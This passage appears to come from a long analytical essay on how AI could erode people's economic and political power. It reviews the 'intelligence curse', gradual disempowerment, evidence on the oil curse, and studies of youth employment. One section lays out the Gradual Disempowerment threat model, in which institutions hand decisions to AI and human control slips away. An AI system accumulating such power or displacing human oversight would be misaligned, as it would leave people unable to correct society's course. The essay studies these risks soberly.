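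They conclude that the distraction charge is largely unsupported. That seems right for public opinion but too strong for institutions. A few laws from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of how officials spend their time, and one of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent loss of control. Neither they nor O'Sullivan compares grants, lobbying budgets or hours of parliamentary time for the two causes, so how far one has displaced the other remains unknown.

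When companies argue against regulation to lawmakers, they appeal to national security and competition with China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes. These appeals seem more useful to them than warnings about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, more than four years before ChatGPT, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The same argument works against both unions that want to slow automation and safety campaigners who want to slow the development of more powerful AI.

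## How losing economic value could cost people political power

Rulers and companies look after ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and military service. If AI supplied the work, revenue and military force instead, people might lose the means to demand a share of the income, perhaps permanently. Researchers who put catastrophic risk first often treat falling wages as the lesser problem because a later government could tax profits and repair the damage, but this assumes that the government would still have a reason to do so.

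Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion in taxes on workers. A quarter of the workers refuse to pay until it funds a health service costing $10 billion a year. Their refusal costs the government $20 billion a year, so giving in is cheaper. Now suppose AI companies provide $90 billion of the revenue and workers only $10 billion. The same refusal costs $2.5 billion a year, so the government saves money by ignoring it. Similarly, a strike puts less pressure on an employer once machines can do the strikers' jobs.

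The workers in this example can still vote. The dispute is mainly about whether votes would keep their power if the government needed nothing else from voters.

### AI as a kind of oil

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI with oil. Many countries rich in natural resources have slower growth, more poverty and less democracy than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government living on oil money doesn't need to tax its people, so it gains little from educating them. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state.

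Drago and Laine think AI will have similar effects because it takes enormous capital to build, few organisations will control it, and those who profit from it won't need many workers. They think powerful organisations care about people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Silicon Valley companies, for example, gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because they badly needed their skills. If AI could do the work, companies would stop hiring and governments would lose their financial reason to pay for schools. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but many could no longer afford to hire them privately.

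However, some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that threat.

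### Owners who no longer need other people

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) starts from the mutual dependence of social classes. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate, and he owed them protection in return. Carvalho thinks AI and robots could end this dependence for the first time, though he presents this as a worst case and doesn't claim it is likely.

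He imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, hires staff and buys food, and the government taxes each of these transactions. If the family used the factory to build robots that cooked, cleaned and farmed its land, it would buy and sell much less, leaving the government fewer transactions to tax. The government could still tax the land and the factory, so taxes would have to change, but the family would not necessarily escape them.

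Carvalho also expects AI companies to gain the kind of power that workers now have through strikes. A company that supplied much of a country's mental labour could threaten to withdraw it, which would amount to a national strike. This threat works only if there are few suppliers. If anyone could run advanced AI cheaply, countries would switch to another system. But cheap AI would still let owners do without workers, so Carvalho thinks democracy would be in danger either way.

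People could also become easier to replace. When AI improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 percent, a student has less reason to learn programming. Fewer skilled programmers then enter the workforce, and employers have more reason to use AI even if it doesn't improve any further.

### Losing control without a coup

In the accounts of Carvalho and of Drago and Laine, a few people end up with the power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even owners could lose it. They think the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without people, which limits how much harm they can do. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, and a government that mistreats its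 soldiers' families risks a mutiny. If AI could spread ideas and staff an army, these limits would disappear.

People could lose political power without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival that let AI decide. Politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. Elections would continue, but voters and politicians would understand less and less of what the government does. Eventually AI operations could use so much land and energy that people struggled to afford necessities, even while the economy was growing quickly.

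Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state could easily protect people from the effects of losing their economic value. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, while the state would depend much less on them. Butterick's worry about handouts from companies would then apply to handouts from the government.

| | Drago and Laine | Carvalho | Kulveit and colleagues |
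|---|---|---|---|
| Why people lose influence | Governments and companies no longer profit from investing in them | Owners no longer need workers | Institutions can run without people |
| Who gains power | Whoever controls AI | A small economic and political elite | Increasingly, AI systems |
| Must AI disobey its users? | No | No | No |
| Are the owners safe? | At least for a while | Largely | No |

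All three accounts could come true without misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. In Drago and Laine's account and in Carvalho's, it is enough that owners and officials follow their incentives. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, it is enough that those who keep people in charge lose out to competitors. The result would still be a loss of control, because no person or institution could correct society's course. Making every AI system obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

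*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume AI keeps improving. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed many people, those people would keep much of their leverage.

### What oil money has done to democracy

Oil states offer the best historical test of whether governments stop listening to citizens whose taxes they don't need. For a long time it seemed that they do, but many of the studies compared oil states with other countries over fairly short periods. Such comparisons can mislead because something else in a country's history might explain why it has both oil and a dictatorship.

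In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past. Higher resource income went with less democracy in only eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In a statistical test covering 163 countries, more oil income went with more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

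Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found two problems with their analysis. First, most of the world became more democratic from the late 1970s, so an oil state could be freer than in its own past and still have fallen behind countries without oil. Second, Haber and Menaldo had assumed that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments seized their assets, mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Before then, most rulers received too little oil money to rely on it.

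When Andersen and Ross allowed the estimated effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980, they found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy in the earlier period, but a pronounced effect in the later one. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratized more than twice as fast as oil producers.

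The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimated how a rise in oil income of $2,618 per person, a fairly large difference between countries, affects a democracy score from 0 to 100. Over five years, the score falls by 1 point if the effect of oil changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures understate the effect on dictatorships because they include democracies, where oil seems to matter less.

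Other research mostly supports Andersen and Ross. The political scientist Ranjit Lall (2017) used statistical methods to fill in missing data and also found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalisations. The reason for the timing is less clear. Another possible explanation is the end of the Cold War, raised in the title of Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018). Andersen and Ross find the largest effect when they date the change to the mid-1980s, before the Cold War ended. That favours nationalisation, but the two events are too close together for the dates to be conclusive.

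If oil money protects dictators, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross tested this with 36 countries where oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Until the peak, these countries' democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years later, they were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of national income in the first ten years, and protests for democracy became more common. Some other event might have coincided with the peaks, though Andersen and colleagues consider this unlikely. The study shows the relationship working in reverse, with rulers conceding more once they had less money of their own.

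### What the oil evidence cannot tell us about AI

Most of this evidence is about dictatorships. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, concludes that oil's most reliable political effect is to stop autocracies from becoming democratic. Its effect on existing democracies is disputed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find harm only under certain conditions, such as in poorer countries. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the question. The oil record therefore gives good reason to worry about autocracies that earn money from AI, but much less reason to expect a rich democracy to collapse.

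The comparison with oil also depends on who owns the resource. Oil strengthened rulers after they took it from private companies, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would need their cooperation. It might neglect its citizens, but only to please those companies. That would be closer to what the owner-class critique describes than to an oil dictatorship.

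Comparing AI to oil may understate the danger to people's political power, because oil gives a ruler only money. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to run the ministries, police the streets and fight. AI and robots could eventually do all of that.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive a windfall. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and an active press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, suggest that Norway was not just lucky. They compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not experienced oil shocks. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic.

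Drago and Laine accept this but reply that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. By their figures, Norway gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil. It needs Norwegians to pay most of the rest and to run the country, so its success doesn't show that a democracy could survive if it didn't need its people for anything.

### Pensioners have power without working

Most pensioners have stopped working and few could fight in a war, yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. Carvalho argues that rich countries cannot dismantle their welfare states, and asks readers to imagine the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American public pension. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that elites might abolish pensions once they no longer needed workers, since pensions survive today even though elites don't need pensioners' work.

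Pensioners have allies who still work, and people would lack such allies if AI replaced all workers. Workers support pensions because they expect to receive one and don't want to support their parents alone. The police officers and civil servants who would have to enforce an unpopular cut also have parents. The example shows that a large group can keep its political power without being useful to employers, but not that everyone could do so at once.

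It also suggests that the people who carry out the government's orders may matter more than the people who produce its income. As long as a government needs human police and soldiers, they could stop it from ignoring an election by refusing to cooperate. A government would not face that problem if it had machines that reliably followed its orders.

### Why elites gave other people the vote

If elites shared power only because they feared workers, democracy would be in danger once that fear was gone. Carvalho draws on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest. Riots endangered the elites themselves, and strikes stopped their factories. AI could make riots less threatening by improving surveillance, and strikes less threatening by running machines that keep working without the strikers.

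But democracy may not need the same conditions to survive as it needed to begin. A nineteenth-century elite could simply refuse to extend the vote, whereas an elite that wanted to abolish it today would have to defeat the people who already have it, along with the courts and parties that depend on elections.

Carvalho also cites research that attributes the spread of voting rights to competition within the elite. A party that expects new voters to support it has reason to give them the vote, whether or not they could start a revolution. If this competition was the main cause, AI would do less damage to people's political power, because politicians would still need votes to beat each other.

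A third explanation is military. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes and military service. Drago and Laine offer a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again if only a few people controlled them.

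These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on which kind of automation would threaten people's power. If fear of strikes sustained democracy, office automation would already threaten it. If the need for soldiers mattered most, people would keep much of their power until machines could replace soldiers.

### Can voters act in time?

Voters would probably have many chances to respond before full automation. People who had lost their jobs would have a strong reason to support redistribution, and they could be a majority. As long as elections are fair and governments obey the results, a small group of owners could not outvote them.

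Carvalho replies that AI could make people less able or less willing to resist. He cites research on China which found that local governments bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped them suppress further protests. He also expects personalised virtual worlds to distract people from politics. The research on China is the better evidence, but voters there could not have stopped the purchases. It shows how AI can help an autocrat who already has power, but offers little evidence of how one would gain power in a democracy.

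The order in which AI replaces different kinds of workers may matter a great deal. Drago and Laine expect robots to lag behind software, so AI might replace many office workers while the government still needed human police and soldiers. Voters would then have a strong reason to act while they still had leverage. If machines could replace the security forces first, people might not realize how weak they had become until they had lost the means to object.

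Institutions could also outlast the conditions that produced them. Drago and Laine agree that laws and cultures change slowly, but they think economic incentives override them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, while industrial societies became freer because they needed educated workers and wealthy consumers. A country that kept spending on people it did not need might fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI.

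Competition between countries does not always quickly eliminate those that spend more on their citizens. Rich countries today differ widely in how much they spend on welfare, and the generous ones have survived. A country that grew more slowly because it supported its citizens might still be rich enough to defend itself. The pressure to cut this support would be much stronger if a small lead in AI brought a decisive military advantage.

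### Divided owners

Owners are unlikely to act as a single group. AI companies compete with each other, their business customers fear high prices, and politicians want to keep companies from becoming more powerful than the government. Any of these groups might seek voters' support against the others. Carvalho accepts that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions or on a faction that sympathises with them.

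Rivals can still agree on some things, and two companies that compete for customers might jointly oppose a tax on both. But the threat in Carvalho's account, and in Drago and Laine's, is much weaker if owners can't cooperate, because one faction can then promise people more than another.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivalry pushes each owner to hand decisions to AI before somebody else does, even if all of them would prefer to stay in charge. Breaking up AI companies might therefore prevent an oligarchy but also speed up the general loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that property does not protect its owners' power when the economy changes rapidly. English aristocrats owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs.

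### Early signs

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75 percent of the Saudi government's revenue. If AI companies supplied a similar share elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

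This measure would also rise if democracy worked well, because a government that taxed AI companies heavily to support people without jobs would depend on those companies for most of its revenue. The government's later actions would be better evidence. The argument would be stronger if the government cut spending on schools and healthcare against voters' wishes and stayed in power, and weaker if it kept raising benefits and left office after losing an election.

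Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how complex laws have become, and how much police forces and armies rely on AI. The last may be the most important, since human officers can refuse an order to ignore an election or fire on a crowd. It would also help to track whether strikes still win concessions in heavily automated industries. If strikes mostly failed there but succeeded elsewhere, workers in those industries would be losing leverage even if they kept their jobs.

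We can't learn much from most of these signs yet, because democratic governments still need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody has seen how a democratic government behaves when it doesn't need them.

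## What has happened to jobs and pay

Employers, like democratic governments, still need people. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A rate that low rules out mass unemployment, but it can't show whether particular people have lost their jobs to AI, because interest rates, consumer spending and much else also affect it. To find out, economists compare workers whose tasks AI could do with workers whose tasks it couldn't.

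### Measuring exposure to AI

Most studies start from O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 800 American occupations. In a widely used measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's AI exposure is the average of its tasks' scores.

These scores describe what AI could do, which may be far from what people use it for. Economists at Anthropic tried to measure actual use with records of how people use the company's AI model, Claude. Their measure, introduced in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory 2026), counts a task only if it appears often enough in work-related conversations. Use that automates a task gets full weight, and use that augments a worker gets half. AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks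 in computing and mathematical jobs, but by this measure Claude covered only 33 percent of them. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had a score of zero. The measure leaves out use of other companies' models.

Fixed exposure scores also miss changes within a job, so an occupation can keep a high score after employers have removed its most exposed tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) examined 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Of the decline in advertised jobs' exposure to AI from late 2023 onwards, it attributes 52 percent to employers advertising different jobs and 39 percent to employers changing the tasks in similar jobs.

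### Why these comparisons don't give totals

Suppose 100 young people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 in other jobs. A few years after the launch of ChatGPT, the numbers are 90 and 110, so the exposed group is 18 percent smaller than the other. This could happen if ten people who would have become programmers became cooks instead. Nobody would be out of work, but the comparison would count each of the ten twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

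The opposite mistake is also possible, because a comparison measures only how differently two groups changed and misses any effect they share. If AI eliminated ten jobs in each group, the comparison would show no effect although 20 jobs had gone. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

The method also assumes that the groups would have followed parallel paths without AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), for example, compares the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter, before and after November 2022. Leaving out the middle half sharpens the contrast, but the two groups differ in much more than their exposure to AI. By Anthropic's measure, workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47 percent more than unexposed workers and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything else that has hurt highly educated workers since 2022 could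 be mistaken for an effect of AI.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

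Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

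Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent in the whole sample.

Employers mostly reduced the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI by hiring fewer of them, so those who lost out were mainly young people looking for such jobs. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

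The declines were also largest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and this pattern weakened steadily with workers' age. In occupations where people mainly use it for help, employment was flat or rising in the original usage data, though later data are more mixed. This broadly fits the earlier wage example, in which a machine that replaced the worker left her worse off, while a tool that still required her work raised her pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, and worse at what they learn from years of practice.

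Pay has changed much less than employment. Base pay followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and the starting pay of young recruits was not obviously related to exposure. But the data leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI could affect. Employers also tend to avoid cutting pay, so they may respond first by hiring fewer people. Azar and co-authors, using a different approach, conclude that AI is already lowering wages.

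Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing the update in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, stress that these are descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. They do not regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

### How the estimate has moved

The headline figure has risen from 13 to 16 to 19 percent since the first version in August 2025, partly because the method changed.

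| Data up to | Method | Shortfall for young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Adjusts for changes affecting each whole firm | 13% |
| September 2025 | Adjusts for changes affecting each whole firm | 16% |
| July 2025 | Simple comparison | 15% |
| June 2026 | Simple comparison | 19% |

The simple comparison shows that the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months. The older method compares changes in a firm's exposed young workforce with changes in the rest of its young workforce, so that a general hiring freeze at one company isn't mistaken for an effect of AI.

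That stricter test has become less convincing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. With these changes and the original sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11 percent to about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. For the next most exposed fifth, the estimated decline grew from about 10 percent to about 12 percent and remained statistically significant. If AI were the main cause, the most exposed jobs should show the clearest decline within firms, and they don't.

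The gap is also much smaller in national data. At the ADP firms, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was 2.2 points and could be due to chance. The two sources show very similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional services, information and finance. They differ most in education, health and public administration.

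Part of the discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Young people may also have found similar work at firms outside the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms. The 19 percent figure is therefore good evidence about the firms in the sample, but a poor measure of how many young Americans have lost opportunities.

### Signs of slower hiring, but not of unemployment

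Massenkoff and McCrory looked for harm to workers in data from the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment. They compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. Their method could detect a widening of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession that raised unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent.

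Unemployment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was also flat, but this is weak reassurance. The survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their previous job, so neither group includes graduates who have never had a job. Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how often young people started new jobs. They estimate that entry into exposed occupations has been 14 percent lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022, with no decline for people over 25.

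The hiring result is barely statistically significant, and some of those young people may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education. It still supports the payroll evidence, because it comes from a different source and appears in the same age group. Anthropic sells the technology it is studying, so it has an interest in the answer, although its chief executive, Amodei, has predicted far greater job losses than the company's economists have found.

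### What happened to AI users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly whether their employers use AI, which an exposure score cannot show. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the researchers matched their answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

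After ChatGPT was released, chatbot users' pay and hours changed no differently from other workers', and the study rules out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used AI every day and for those who said it saved them more than an hour a day. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

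If those workers judged their time savings correctly, the savings did not raise their pay. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, so their employers may have got more work for the same money. That would fit the critics' argument about who gains from AI. But the workers may have overestimated how much time they saved, or they may have valued having easier work.

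In Denmark, as in the United States, early-career employment has fallen in several occupations exposed to AI. The Danish decline was no faster at workplaces that encouraged the use of AI. Across the occupations in the study, the share of jobs held by early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of this, even allowing for the margin of error.

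This is stronger evidence against AI as the cause than anything in the American payroll data, because it compares workplaces that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. However, the comparison would miss any employers that had not adopted AI but stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it soon. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had not affected their pay, but their survey covered only people with jobs, so it left out people who could not get hired.

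The other weakness is that many Danish workers used AI lightly. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and provided training, only 28 percent of workers used one every day.

Chatbot users in Denmark were more likely than other workers to move into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. People often change occupation for better pay, so AI may account for only part of the difference.

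### American firms that recruit AI specialists

Junior employment did fall at American firms that committed more to AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online résumés to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one person to build generative AI into its work. The 3.7 percent of firms that qualified accounted for about 16 percent of employment in the data.

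Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment at adopters then fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Slower hiring again explains most of the decline. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' ads for junior jobs, which makes it more likely that AI was involved.

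The Danish and American results can both be right. Encouraging employees to use a chatbot costs little, and 43 percent of the Danish workplaces did it. A firm that recruits specialists to change how it works probably plans to automate more than one that only encourages chatbot use.

However, the decline began surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's launch. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, though they cannot confirm this from their data. If they are right, the decline may be temporary in firms that expected too much of AI. Their explanation would also support the version of the critique in which workers lose out because employers believe AI can do their work, whether or not it can.

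### Interest rates, remote work and education

A popular chart described in Lodefalk (2026) shows American share prices rising by more than 70 percent since November 2022 while job openings fell by more than 30 percent. AI is not the only possible cause of the fall in openings, though many people have blamed it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Employers had also changed how people work during the pandemic.

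Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several possible causes by adjusting for how much each occupation depends on them. The table shows how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. As a rough guide, a gap of less than twice its standard error could be due to chance.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
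|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so the test may understate how much the 2022 rate rises hurt office work.

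Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the role of interest rates in another way, using unexpected changes in monetary policy to see whether junior employment responds differently at AI adopters than at other firms. They found no evidence that it does. They also compared firms within the same industry, which reduces the chance that a slump in technology companies explains their result. The Danish study compares people within the same occupation, so a rate rise that hurt all journalists, for example, would affect both groups being compared. Massenkoff and McCrory do not separately test the effects of interest rates or remote work.

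Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. It may make employers less willing to take on beginners, who learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI weakens considerably once they account for remote work, so it treats AI's effect on demand for junior workers as unresolved.

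Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation on the ADP payrolls and got the opposite result. AI exposure predicted a falling share of young recruits even more strongly after accounting for remote work. The two teams used different data and defined junior workers differently, one by job seniority and the other by age. Nobody has yet shown which result holds for the whole country. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not might not settle the question, because firms that embraced remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

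Adjusting for education reduces the gap by about half. College graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in each of the least exposed occupations, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduates with everyone else. Some of the gap could reflect lost schooling during the pandemic, which may have left students less prepared for graduate jobs. But if AI is best at textbook knowledge, it should hurt graduates most, and adjusting for education would hide some of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the figures with and without this adjustment as a range.

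Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, by which time a return to normal should have ended. Something new has probably hurt these workers since then. AI is a plausible cause, but the timing alone can't show that it is responsible.

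### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, though laid-off workers such as copywriters are unlikely to get those jobs.

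The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low, because it depends on what employers choose to say. A company that hired too many people or lost customers can make itself look modern by saying AI is the reason for its layoffs, and investors may reward it, as they did the technology company in Butterick's example. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

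Employers' predictions have been unreliable too. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey of 804 American hiring managers in which 78 percent expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In the payroll data, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, which does not fit a wave of layoffs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI.

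Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss most of the harm that the hiring studies describe, because a firm that decides not to recruit ten graduates lays nobody off and has nothing to announce.

### Evidence from other countries

Research from other rich countries is also divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites a Swedish study that found young workers losing ground in exposed occupations. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the OECD thinks language models have played a limited role in young people's difficulties, and that the European Central Bank blames the euro area's weak labour market on a cyclical slowdown. But the paper also points out that the payroll evidence is more specific than these assessments, because it separates young workers in exposed jobs from everyone else.

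There is very little sound evidence from poorer countries. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), research from China found that after ChatGPT's launch, occupations more exposed to AI attracted more applications but fewer positive responses from employers. Employers may want fewer people for these jobs. But AI also makes applications easy to write, and if people send more for the same number of vacancies, more will be rejected.

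Researchers have estimated how exposed jobs in Latin America are to AI, but there are few estimates of its effects. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates that generative AI could influence 26 to 38 percent of jobs there, while only 2 to 5 percent face a serious risk of automation. Informal workers, who have no formal contract or legal protection, are much less exposed. Many of them do work that AI can't easily do, but they could still suffer if people who lost formal jobs began competing with them.

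### Where the studies agree

| Study | Groups compared | Data up to | Young or junior workers | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs | No comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Most exposed and unexposed workers | Early 2026 at the latest | 14% fewer starts in exposed jobs | No clear rise in unemployment |
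| Humlum and Vestergaard | AI adopters and non-adopters | December 2024 | No difference at adopting workplaces | No average effect above 2% on pay or hours |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms with and without AI recruitment | Early 2025 | About 9% fewer junior jobs at adopters | No break in the trend for senior jobs |

None of the four studies finds that AI has put large numbers of experienced people out of work. Both studies that measure pay find little change. All three American studies find weaker hiring of young or junior workers, and the Danish records show a similar decline in some occupations. The studies reach different conclusions about whether AI caused these declines.

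Their data cover very different AI systems. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most workers who used AI were asking a chatbot for help with writing, ideas or code. AI systems improved a lot even during that period, with scores on software engineering tests rising from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger's employment data end a few months later, before AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves were widely used at work.

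Only the ADP data extend far into the period of AI agents, and the main exposure scores that Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply to them reflect what language models could do in early 2023. Some jobs scored as less exposed may have become easier to automate since then, which would make the measured gap too small. None of the studies covers models released in the second half of 2026.

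## Whether employers have gained power over their workers

Counts of jobs don't show whether workers have lost bargaining power, so economists measure how readily people leave an employer that pays badly.

### How employers can underpay workers

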